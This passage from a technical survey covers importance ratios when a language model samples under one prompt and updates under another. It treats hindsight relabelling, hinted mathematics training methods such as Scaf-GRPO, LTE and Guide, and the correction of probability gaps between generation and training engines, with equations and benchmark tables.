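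Tian and colleagues also prove that a token ratio near 1 doesn't show that the preceding text is likely under the current policy. In their two-token example, the second token has a ratio of exactly 1, while the first can be arbitrarily improbable under the current policy. They measure the mismatch with the chi-square divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. If a share $m$ of the training tokens follows an opening whose ratio is $r$, the divergence is at least $m(1-r)^2/r$. If a hint makes an opening 1,000 times as likely and half of the tokens follow it, this lower bound is about 500.

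To fix this, they drop an entire response if it has a negative advantage and contains a marked token. Together with the wider clip, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.8% to 48.0%, slightly above the 47.3% of standard GRPO with fresher data. Dropping these responses removed about 4% of tokens on average. They still needed an upper limit on the ratios, because accuracy fell to 43.6% without one.

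Extreme ratios develop over many updates when the data is stale, but a hint can produce them before the first update, in successes as well as failures. Tian and colleagues' rule removes only failures, so on hinted rollouts it would discard the failed responses that relied heavily on the hint and keep the successful ones that did the same. The later tokens of those successes would still have nearly full weight, so the update would again favour the behaviour that the sampling prompt produced.

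## Hindsight policy gradients: changing the goal after the episode

The problem of sampling under one prompt and updating under another predates its use with language models. In robotics and games, an agent often pursues a different goal in each episode, and most of its early attempts fail. For example, a robot told to push a block to one spot on a table may push it to another. A trainer can still use that episode to teach the robot how to move the block to where it ended up, since the robot succeeded at that goal.

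The original goal corresponds to the sampling prompt $g$, because it influenced the agent's actions, and the new goal corresponds to the update prompt $x$. An action again corresponds to a token. The *state* is the agent's situation at each step.

### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this relabelling for agents that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. After an episode, the trainer stores each step with the original goal and again with a goal that the agent reached, such as the final state, and recomputes the reward for the new goal. In one test, an agent had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. It handled strings of up to 50 bits with relabelling but only 13 without, because it almost never reached a longer target by chance. A simulated robot arm learned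 three tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box) almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it, using the same learning algorithm in both cases.

These agents needed no importance ratios because they learned a *value function* $Q(s,a,x)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing $x$. The trainer moves it towards the target

$$r(s,a,x)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',x),$$

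where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The original goal does not appear in this target. It influenced which action the agent tried, but the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the goal. A policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so changing the goal changes the distribution that the average should use.

Relabelling can still bias value estimates when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lever opens a door one time in ten. If the trainer makes "open the door" the new goal only after episodes where the door opened, the relabelled data show the lever working every time. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight replay has no such bias in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable, and *USHER* (2022) uses importance sampling to remove the bias in stochastic environments.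 Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result.

### Reweighting an episode for another goal

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, extended relabelling to policy gradients. Their agent has a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,g)$, a single network that takes in the state and the goal and gives each action a probability. An episode $\tau$ with states $s_1,\dots,s_T$ has the probability

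$$p(\tau\mid g)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,g)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

To reuse the episode for the new goal $x$, the trainer needs $p(\tau\mid x)/p(\tau\mid g)$. The factors that describe the environment are the same under both goals, so they cancel and leave

$$\prod_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k,x)}{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k,g)}.$$

This ratio is the whole-response cross-prompt ratio with actions in place of tokens. Rauber and colleagues made one update per batch, so the numerator and denominator use the same parameters. Each factor in the product therefore reflects only the change in context, not parameter drift.

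The aim is to raise the expected reward averaged over the goals the environment may set, where goal $x$ has probability $p(x)$. One episode can contribute to the gradient for every goal. "Hindsight Policy Gradients" studies tasks in which only reaching a goal earns a reward, so the goals the agent missed drop out of the sum over goals.

The simplest estimator multiplies every reward by the full product. The *per-decision* form uses only the ratios of the actions that came before the reward:

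$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\Bigl[\sum_x p(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,x)\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{t'-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k,x)}{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k,g)}\Bigr)r(s_{t'},x)\Bigr]$$

Both forms have the same mean. Later actions cannot change an earlier reward, and their ratios average 1, so including them only adds noise.

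Suppose an agent heading for city C passes through city B after two steps, and the trainer relabels the episode with B as the goal. The first two actions have ratios of 0.9 and 0.8. The third has a ratio of 0.01, because an agent that wanted to be in B would not have travelled on. The full product of all three ratios gives the reward for reaching B a weight of 0.0072, while the per-decision form uses only the first two and gives it 0.72. Rauber and colleagues point out that a relabelled goal often lies on the way to the original one, so the ratios for the actions leading to it need not be small.

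The per-decision form does not help when a language model's reward depends on the finished response. Every token comes before the reward, so the weight is still the product of the probability ratios for all the tokens.

Rauber and colleagues also derive a version with advantages, in which the product stops at the current action. The advantage must be the one for the new goal, as in Cai and colleagues' formula for tokens. With a value function $V(s,x)$ for that goal, one can estimate this advantage from a single step taken while pursuing another goal, as $r(s_{t+1},x)+V(s_{t+1},x)-V(s_t,x)$.

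### Self-normalised weights

In preliminary experiments the per-decision estimator made learning unstable, probably because of its high variance. Rauber and colleagues therefore divided each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. If $w_i$ is the product of ratios for rollout $i$, up to a given step and for a given new goal, the plain estimator gives the rollout a weight of $w_i/N$ in a batch of $N$. The *self-normalised* weight is

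$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j}.$$

These weights add up to 1, so one rollout with a very large ratio can no longer produce a very large update. *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) adopted the same technique to avoid instability.

The normalized estimate is biased because its denominator varies from batch to batch together with its numerator. The bias disappears as the batch grows, since the average of the $w_j$ approaches 1. The two-response example from the previous section shows how large the bias can be in small batches. In that example, the ratios are 0.222 for response A and 8 for response B, and the correct gradient with raw rewards is −0.08.

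| Rollouts in the batch | Average gradient with self-normalised weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.34 |
| 8 | +0.10 |
| 64 | −0.07 |
| Unlimited | −0.08 |

A single rollout always gets a normalised weight of 1, so the result is the same as with no correction. In the 43% of groups of eight that contain only A, normalisation gives the responses full weight instead of 0.222, which reverses the sign of the average gradient. With 64 rollouts the sign is correct, and the standard deviation is 0.054, compared with 0.063 for the exact weights. The reduction is small here because no weight exceeds 8, but it can be much larger when the weights are products over many steps.

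Normalisation can also hide a large difference between the two goals. Suppose every episode in a batch of $N$ is about a trillion times less likely under the new goal than under the original. The exact weights would make the update almost zero. After normalisation, however, each weight is close to $1/N$, so the trainer uses the episodes as if the agent had been pursuing the new goal. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can become equal in this way in the worst case. The problem can still be detected from the average weight before normalisation, which would be near zero instead of 1.

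### Results in games and simulated robotics

Rauber and colleagues compared self-normalised hindsight gradients with ordinary policy gradients on the same kind of goal-conditioned policy. The tasks were bit flipping, reaching a position in two grid worlds and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and FetchPush, in which a simulated arm pushes a block to a target. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, and a larger one for reaching it sooner. The scores below are average rewards over all the evaluations during training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance.

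| Task | Maximum steps | Ordinary, batch of 2 | Hindsight, batch of 2 | Ordinary, batch of 16 | Hindsight, batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping, 8 bits | 9 | 1.81 | 4.60 | 3.44 | 4.72 |
| Bit flipping, 16 bits | 17 | 0.00 | 7.11 | 0.00 | 7.39 |
| Empty room | 32 | 12.54 | 20.22 | 10.96 | 16.83 |
| Four rooms | 32 | 4.64 | 7.38 | 6.12 | 8.75 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 28 | 5.29 | 6.58 | 6.92 | 6.80 |
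| FetchPush | 50 | 3.48 | 6.10 | 4.42 | 13.15 |

Hindsight had the clearest advantage in tasks where agents were least likely to succeed by chance. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible targets, so ordinary training almost never received a reward to learn from. In Ms. Pac-Man with the larger batch, the two methods scored about the same. Training there used only three of the goals reached in each episode to save computation, which Rauber and colleagues suspect weakened the method. FetchPush training also used only a subset of the goals, but hindsight still produced a large gain. However, using a subset removes the estimator's theoretical guarantee of approaching the true gradient in large batches.

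"Hindsight Policy Gradients" also reports results with the ratios removed and the relabelling kept. Performance was then more sensitive to the learning rate, which supports using the ratios, at least for episodes of this length. In bit flipping, policies trained with a learned baseline became excellent and then deteriorated, probably because the agent was already succeeding while the baseline's estimates of its success were still poor.

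Hindsight policy gradients did far better than a value learner with hindsight replay in FetchPush, but far worse in the four rooms and Ms. Pac-Man. Crowder and McKenzie (2024), in *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization*, later found that relabelling greatly sped up PPO in a predator-prey simulation, although changing the goal after the episode violates PPO's assumption about where its data come from.

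### A new goal brings a new reward

In all these methods, the trainer recomputes the reward when the goal changes. The agent can then learn from an episode that earned nothing for $g$, because the same episode can earn a reward for $x$. Many methods for language models instead use the same reward for both prompts. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, compare the final answer with the same correct answer whether or not the model saw a hint, so the learning signal comes from the hint's effect on what the model writes.

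The difference matters because the importance ratio corrects only the probabilities. If the reward still measures success at $g$, even an exactly weighted update trains the model to do $g$'s task when given $x$. A single reward is appropriate when both prompts set the same task, such as the same problem with and without a hint.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied relabelling to language models that must follow instructions with several constraints, such as length, format and style. A response earns a reward of 1 if it meets all the constraints and 0 otherwise. After a failure, the trainer can delete the unmet constraints from the instruction and train on the same response again, now with a reward of 1. The update uses a clipped cross-prompt ratio for each token. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter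 Llama model from 71.2% to 83.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of constraints met reached 79.1%.

Every replayed response in that method has the highest possible reward, so its advantage should not be negative. The clip then acts only on tokens that the shortened instruction makes more likely than the original did. Clipping removed the gradients of more tokens than in ordinary training, but the affected tokens tended to be connecting words, and the model still learned faster.

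*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to relabel failures by robots that follow instructions in words. From a video of one failed attempt, the model writes an instruction for what the robot actually did. It then scores every attempt in the group on that instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. Attempts in the same group can therefore still get different scores, as GRPO requires.

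Xu and colleagues found that the method needs both the new instruction and the new reward. Rephrasing the original instruction while keeping its rewards barely improved on GRPO, and neither did rescoring the attempts on the original instruction. Changing both matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the rollouts. In a separate test, they shuffled the new instructions between groups but kept the rewards the same, and success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to zero.

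### When the product of ratios collapses

Xu and colleagues also tried the exact correction of Rauber and colleagues on these robots. The median product of ratios was $1.9\times10^{-12}$, and 16.6% of the products were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The largest tenth of the products made up 68.7% of the total weight. Training with either the exact or the self-normalised weights gave worse results than plain GRPO, which does not use relabelled episodes.

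They therefore gave each step its own cross-prompt ratio, which had a median of 0.94. A typical action was almost as likely under the new instruction as under the old one, but the whole episode was much less likely, because a ratio of 0.94 at each of about 440 steps multiplies to roughly the median product above. Like GRPO's token ratio, the per-step ratio biases the gradient, but training was stable. On a physical robot arm, success at putting a container in a bowl rose from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

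The bias may have done little harm because Xu and colleagues tested the robot on the original instruction, under which it had sampled the failures, and not on the new one. Relabelled episodes were useful if they taught movements that the original task also needed, and that did not require an exact gradient for the new instruction.

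## Hinted mathematics problems: three ways to write the ratio

Hindsight relabelling does not suit mathematics, because a wrong answer to one problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth learning. Trainers therefore add a hint to the prompt before sampling and collect some correct answers. They update the model hoping that it will solve the problem without the hint, which users will not supply.

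### When every answer in a group is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, work out how often a group avoids both cases. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

A group of eight attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one success when the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and a 0.8% chance when it succeeds once in 1,000. In the second case, a group would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of containing a success. The expected reward still has a gradient on such a problem, but a small sample almost never contains the success needed to estimate it.

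A few extra attempts do not solve this. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, gave the model eight more tries whenever the first eight failed. This raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 34.8% to 36.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but lowered it from 44.0% to 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

A hint raises $p$ instead. The chance of a mixed group is highest when $p$ is one half, so the ideal hint lets the model succeed about half the time. A hint that reveals the solution makes every answer correct, and the advantages are zero again.

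The choice of ratio determines what the model learns from a hinted success. Let $P_g$ and $P_x$ be the model's chances of solving the problem with and without the hint, and suppose the trainer keeps one correct hinted answer. Before the parameters change, the average gradient from that answer, omitting its advantage, is as follows.

| Ratio | Average gradient from one correct hinted answer | Effect |
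|---|---|---|
| Matched | $\nabla_\theta\log P_g$ | Raises the chance of success with the hint |
| Cross-prompt, whole response | $\dfrac{P_x}{P_g}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_x$ | Raises the chance of success without the hint |
| Update-prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g)}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\mid y\text{ correct}]$ | Copies correct hinted answers into the unhinted prompt |

The exact correction has the right target but barely changes the model. If the hint raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one half, the factor $P_x/P_g$ is 0.002. The matched ratio has no such factor, but it helps with the problem without the hint only because the model uses the same parameters for both prompts.

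### Scaf-GRPO: the hint in both halves

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the matched ratio. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, first turns the reference solution of each training problem into three kinds of hint. A knowledge hint names a concept or formula, a planning hint outlines a strategy, and a solution hint gives concrete calculation steps. Each kind has four parts, which the trainer reveals one at a time.

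For the first 15% of training the model works without hints, because some early failures have causes, such as an unfamiliar answer format, that the model soon learns to handle by itself. After that, whenever all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the trainer goes through the hints from the most abstract to the most concrete and samples a new answer with each. It stops at the first correct answer, which replaces a randomly chosen failure. If even the full-solution hint fails, the group stays as it was.

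The new group has one success and seven failures, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The ratio for the hinted answer includes the hint in both the numerator and the denominator, while the ratios for the seven failures use the bare problem in both. The failures therefore train the model on the bare problem, but the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. When nearly every possible answer is wrong, lowering the probability of a random selection of wrong answers thus has almost no effect on average, and almost all the useful signal comes from the hinted answer.

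Zhang and colleagues compared the matched ratio with the clipped cross-prompt ratio on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tested without hints on seven benchmarks, the trained models averaged 45.2% with plain GRPO, 47.3% with the cross-prompt ratio and 50.9% with the matched ratio. The share of tokens with ratios below 0.8 or above 1.2 stayed low with the matched ratio but was much higher and fluctuated widely with the cross-prompt ratio.

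They conclude that the mismatch between the prompts destabilises training and that clipping cuts off the learning signal. The second conclusion is doubtful. Only correct hinted answers enter the group, so their advantages are always positive, and clipping does not remove the tokens that the hint made more likely. These tokens can fall outside the clipping interval and still contribute to the update, but with small weights, which may explain the weaker result better than clipping does.

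The cross-prompt version still beat plain GRPO by 2.1 points, so the mismatch did not ruin training either. That version used a separate ratio for each token, so it did not shrink the whole answer by a factor like the 0.002 above, and the model could still imitate much of the hinted solution.

The 3.6-point gap between the two ratios is also uncertain. The scores use one answer per problem from the best checkpoint of each run. Two of the seven benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME competition, which have 30 problems each. The matched version solved two more problems than the cross-prompt version in each edition, and those four problems account for more than half of the gap in the average. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, Scaf-GRPO's advantage over plain GRPO fell from 5.7 points to 3.3, but they did not include the cross-prompt version in that comparison.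 The result also may not generalise to other kinds of added prompt, since a method called P2O gave the opposite result on whether to keep the added text in the update.

The experiments more clearly support giving the model as little help as possible. Going straight to the solution hints lowered the average from 50.9% to 48.4%, and revealing all four parts of a hint at once lowered it to 47.7%. Offering hints from the first step of training lowered it to 46.2%, barely above plain GRPO. With a weaker hint, the model does more of the work itself, so its answer is probably closer to one it could write unaided.

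### LTE: reshaping the cross-prompt ratio

Tang and colleagues' method, Learning from Trial and Error (LTE), uses milder hints, which need no stronger model or reference solution. When all eight answers fail, LTE adds the wrong final answers to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid them. If some answers ran past the length limit, it also adds a request for concise reasoning. The prompt also includes an instruction not to mention the hint, so that the text will make sense without it. The model then makes eight more attempts, and each correct one replaces a randomly chosen failure.

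On paper, LTE gives each token of a hinted answer the cross-prompt ratio $r$. It does not clip this ratio but passes it through a function taken from LUFFY, an earlier method that mixes solutions by a stronger model into GRPO's groups:

$$f(r)=\frac{r}{r+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1.$$

The effect on training depends on the slope of the reshaping function. An unclipped ratio multiplies a token's gradient by $r$, whereas the reshaped ratio multiplies it by $\gamma r/(r+\gamma)^2$.

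| Ratio $r$ | Weight without reshaping | Weight with reshaping | Reshaped weight relative to a token with $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.12 |

Without reshaping, a token that the hint made ten times as likely has a tenth of the influence of a token that the hint did not affect. With reshaping, it has three times the influence of the unaffected token. The function thus reverses the correction over most of this range and favours tokens to which the model assigns a low but not near-zero probability. This speeds up imitation but introduces bias.

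Tang and colleagues' implementation departs further from the formula by setting the denominator of the ratio to 1 to save computation. This makes $r$ the token's probability under the bare problem, so the sampling prompt no longer enters the calculation. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.1 without it, while another has a probability of 0.1 in both cases because the sentence could continue in many ways. The true ratios are 0.11 and 1, but LTE uses 0.1 for both and gives both the maximum weight. In effect, the method trains the model to imitate correct hinted answers, concentrating on tokens that are unlikely without the hint.

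Their ablations on the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that the exact form of the weight matters less than having hinted successes at all.

| Training | Accuracy of a single answer, average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 34.8% |
| LTE | 39.6% |
| LTE without reshaping | 40.3% |
| LTE with ordinary GRPO updates on hinted answers | 38.1% |

Removing the reshaping did not hurt performance. In the last row, the standard GRPO formula replaces the special treatment of hinted answers. This is the update-prompt ratio, with the bare problem in both the numerator and the denominator, and it kept about 70% of LTE's gain over GRPO. Leaving out the correction may have had so little effect here because a list of wrong answers probably changes the model's reasoning less than a partial solution would.

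In another ablation, they set the importance ratio to 1 and training almost failed, which they take as evidence that importance sampling is necessary. But the ratio they name is the one for unhinted answers. Replacing it with a constant would remove its gradient, so the model would learn nothing from those answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether hinted answers need a correction.

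### Guide: a correction that worked only without the clip

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes Guide, an earlier method that used the cross-prompt ratio. When every unhinted answer to a problem fails, Guide samples an equal number of hinted answers, using hints that GPT-4o wrote from a human solution. It keeps both correct and incorrect hinted answers, and calculates advantages over the hinted and unhinted answers together.

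Their published objective clips the cross-prompt ratio in the usual way, but training with it diverged after about 50 steps. Removing the clip made training stable. Training with the update-prompt ratio was also unstable, much like the collapse that Agrawal and colleagues saw in *Off-Context GRPO* when they left out the correction.

Under the formula, clipping can only remove gradients here, which does not support Nath and colleagues' suggestion that it makes gradients unstable by inflating the small ratios of hinted tokens. A more likely cause is that clipping removes gradients from failed hinted answers but leaves them in successful ones, so the update moves the model towards the hinted text with no opposing gradients from the failures. Nath and colleagues did not test this explanation.

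Guide adds its own reshaping, which multiplies each ratio $w$ by $1/(P_{90}+w)$, where $P_{90}$ is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that answer. This again raises the relative influence of tokens with low ratios, but it adapts to how far the hint changed each answer. Nath and colleagues saw modest gains in preliminary tests but do not firmly recommend it.

The experiments also varied how often the model received hints. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 51.0% with hints only when every answer was wrong, and 50.5% with hints whenever fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. Hinting every answer gave 41.0%, compared with 49.3% for plain GRPO and 38.4% for the untrained model. With an exact correction, hinting every answer would add noise but leave the average gradient unchanged. The large drop suggests that the noise was severe, that Guide's reshaped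 token-level ratios left much of the hint's influence in place, or both.

Nath and colleagues also offer a proof that Guide learns faster than GRPO. One of its lemmas is that the gradient of an answer's log-probability with the hint is always a positive multiple of the gradient without it. This cannot be true in general, because a change in the parameters can make an answer more likely with the hint and less likely without it. If the lemma did hold, everything the model learned with a hint would carry over to the bare problem without a correction.

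### Beacon: the clipped ratio in an agent that uses tools

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the clipped cross-prompt ratio to a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop, rotate or measure them. When all eight of the model's attempts at a question fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro tries to solve it with code. If Gemini's answer is correct, it condenses the key steps into a hint that leaves out the answer. The model then makes eight attempts with the hint. The trainer removes the hint for the update and leaves the code's outputs out of the loss. The probabilities of these outputs would cancel from the ratio anyway, as those of a robot's environment do in hindsight policy gradients.

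Beacon differs from Guide in its baseline. Suppose all eight unhinted answers fail and four of the eight hinted ones succeed. Guide compares every answer with the overall mean of 0.25, so hinted successes get an advantage of +1.73 and hinted failures get −0.58, an average of +0.58 per hinted answer. Beacon normalises the hinted group separately, so its successes get +1 and its failures −1, an average of zero. This avoids a general push towards hinted text, although the one-sided clip restores some of it.

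Wang and colleagues cite Guide for the cross-prompt ratio but keep the clip that Guide had to remove. They report no divergence in their single pass through the data. Training with the clip therefore does not always fail as it did in Guide, but the two projects differ in too many ways to show why their results differed.

The gains from hints were small. Over 13 benchmarks, adding hinted groups to GRPO raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 57.6%. When the reward also discouraged unnecessary tool use, hints raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 59.0%. In the second comparison, accuracy on five of the benchmarks rose slightly when the model could use tools and fell from 52.2% to 51.6% when it could not. The model therefore appears to have learned tool use from the hints rather than better reasoning in general. Wang and colleagues did not compare their ratio with the alternatives, which might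 have given similar gains.

### Self-hinting: the whole group sees the hint

Liao and colleagues have the model write its own hints during training, each a short plan based on the reference solution but without the full working. If all answers to a problem fail, the trainer has the model write a more detailed plan and samples a whole new group, repeating this until at least one answer is correct or the most detailed level is reached. The hint stays in the prompt for the update, so the ratio is again the matched one. Unlike Scaf-GRPO, the method compares hinted answers only with one another, so each update is ordinary GRPO on a longer prompt.

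They reject the update-prompt ratio because it does not follow the gradient of any on-policy objective and because, they argue, it is much less stable when rewards are rare. The first objection does not apply to the exact cross-prompt ratio.

As the model improves, a fixed hint can become too strong and make every answer correct. Liao and colleagues therefore let the current model rewrite the hints throughout training. These hints worked better than hints the initial model had written once and hints from a stronger model.

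### Does the learning carry over to the bare problem?

None of these methods use the hint at test time. The table shows their gains, in percentage points, over the same training without hints. The benchmarks and training data differ between methods, so these gains can't be used to rank them.

| Source | Model | Ratio for hinted answers | Gain without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matched, clipped | 3.3 |
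| Liao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Matched | 1.3 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Token's unhinted probability, reshaped | 5.0 |
| Nath and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Cross-prompt, unclipped and reshaped | 1.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cross-prompt, clipped | 0.5 |

Higher scores on tests without hints show that hinted training helped, but they don't measure how much of the skill gained with hints carried over. Most updates in these runs come from unhinted answers. In Scaf-GRPO, for example, only 17.4% of the samples triggered the search for a hint.

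Counting individual problems gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted the training problems that the model first solved only with a hint and later solved alone, and compared them with the problems that plain GRPO went from failing completely to solving. Over the first 300 steps, the counts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were 2,670 with Scaf-GRPO and 1,123 with plain GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model used in the test of ratios, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434.

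Tang and colleagues tracked the number of training problems on which all eight unhinted answers failed. With plain GRPO, the number stopped falling after about 150 steps, whereas with LTE it kept falling into the second half of training. Since they counted failures before adding any hint, the model must have become better at solving the problems without hints. After five days of training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% with LTE and 44.0% with GRPO, so LTE also had an advantage at equal training time.

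The strongest evidence for the matched ratio comes from 4,500 problems that Liao and colleagues chose because the model had never solved them during ordinary training. Even with 32 answers per group, training on these problems without hints improved test accuracy only slightly, and accuracy later declined as the model overfitted to the few problems it could solve. Training with any kind of hint led to better results on the tests, which had no hints. Nearly all of the extra signal came from answers that the model both wrote and learned from with a hint in the prompt, so some of what it learned must have carried over to unhinted problems without correction.

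*Teach to Learn* (2026) describes *hinted reward shift*, in which training increasingly improves the model's use of hints rather than its unaided performance. With hints, hard problems keep producing groups that mix correct and incorrect answers, so hinted answers continue to receive large advantages throughout training. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the gradients from hinted and unhinted answers were often nearly orthogonal, so a small step along one gradient would barely improve performance in the other setting.

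The gradient measurement needs some caution because problems receive hints only when every unhinted attempt fails. The two gradients in this training objective therefore come from different problems, and could be nearly orthogonal even if neither set had hints. A second experiment tests transfer more directly by varying the number of hints per failed problem. Several hints produced faster gains at first, but accuracy without hints later declined, while a single hint gave slower and steadier improvement.

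*Teach to Learn* therefore keeps the matched ratio but reduces the influence of hinted answers as the model improves. It multiplies their advantages by

$$\beta=\operatorname{clip}(\kappa\,p^{\gamma},0,1),\qquad p=\frac{\text{share of groups with no success}}{\text{share with no success}+\text{share with mixed results}}.$$

The shares are running averages over unhinted groups, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the weight, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it falls. With both set to 1, for example, the weight is 0.75 when 60% of groups have no success and 20% are mixed, and 0.25 when those shares are reversed. The weight limits how long the model trains under a prompt that it will not see in use, but it does not correct for the change of prompt.

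On nine mathematics benchmarks without hints, the method beat the best competing method by 1.0 points on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 2.8 on Qwen3-1.7B and 4.3 on Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain may come from the method's other components, since it also rewards the model for writing useful hints and removes the part of the resulting gradient that works against solving problems.

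## Truncating and masking extreme ratios: from engine mismatch to P2O

The methods for hinted problems each handled extreme ratios differently. Trainers already had simpler tools for a related problem that arises even when the prompt stays the same. Large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When these probabilities differ greatly, the tools cap the token's weight or drop the token. P2O, a method first released in March 2026, uses one of these tools after deliberately changing the prompt.

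### Same parameters, different probabilities

Generating text one token at a time and computing gradients over finished text require different code, so most systems use one engine for generation, such as vLLM, and another for training, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that on-policy training accidentally becomes off-policy as a result. In their tests, the two engines gave some tokens clearly different probabilities even with the same parameters, and in the worst cases a token had a probability of 1 in one engine and 0 in the other.

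Much of the gap comes from rounding. The engines add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding gives them slightly different sums. The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model uses.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the effect of engine mismatch by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability gap between vLLM and the trainer was small, but the worst tokens had gaps near 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with the plain policy gradient improved for 280 steps with vLLM, then its validation reward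 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.534. The runs differed only in the engine, so small numerical gaps can be enough to ruin training.

### Two ways to limit the weight

The correction is another importance ratio. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call it the mismatch ratio and keep it apart from the drift ratio that GRPO already uses:

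$$k_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The superscripts name the engine that computes the probability. Both engines use the old parameters in $k_t$, so it measures only their disagreement. The trainer then maximises the average over tokens of

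$$w(k_t)\,\min\bigl(\rho_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $w$ is one of the following functions.

| Correction | Weight $w(k)$ |
|---|---|
| Exact, for each token | $k$ |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(k,C)$ |
| Masked importance sampling | $k$ if $k\le C$, otherwise 0 |
| IcePop, a mask with two bounds | $k$ if $\alpha\le k\le\beta$, otherwise 0 |

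Yao and colleagues proposed the truncated version. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that truncation stabilises training even when the generation engine stores numbers at much lower precision.

Truncation reduces a weight above the limit to the limit, while masking removes the token from the update. In the two-response example, A has a weight of 0.222 and B a weight of 8, so a limit of 2 affects only B. With centred rewards, the gradient is −0.026 under truncation and −0.008 under masking, compared with a correct value of −0.08. Masking makes sense if extreme ratios are numerical errors that carry no information. In the example, however, B is the better answer, so masking discards most of the useful signal.

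Yu and colleagues compared these corrections on three mixture-of-experts models trained on grade-school mathematics. The scores are average accuracies over five benchmarks and three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact, for each token | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
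| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated (their method) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

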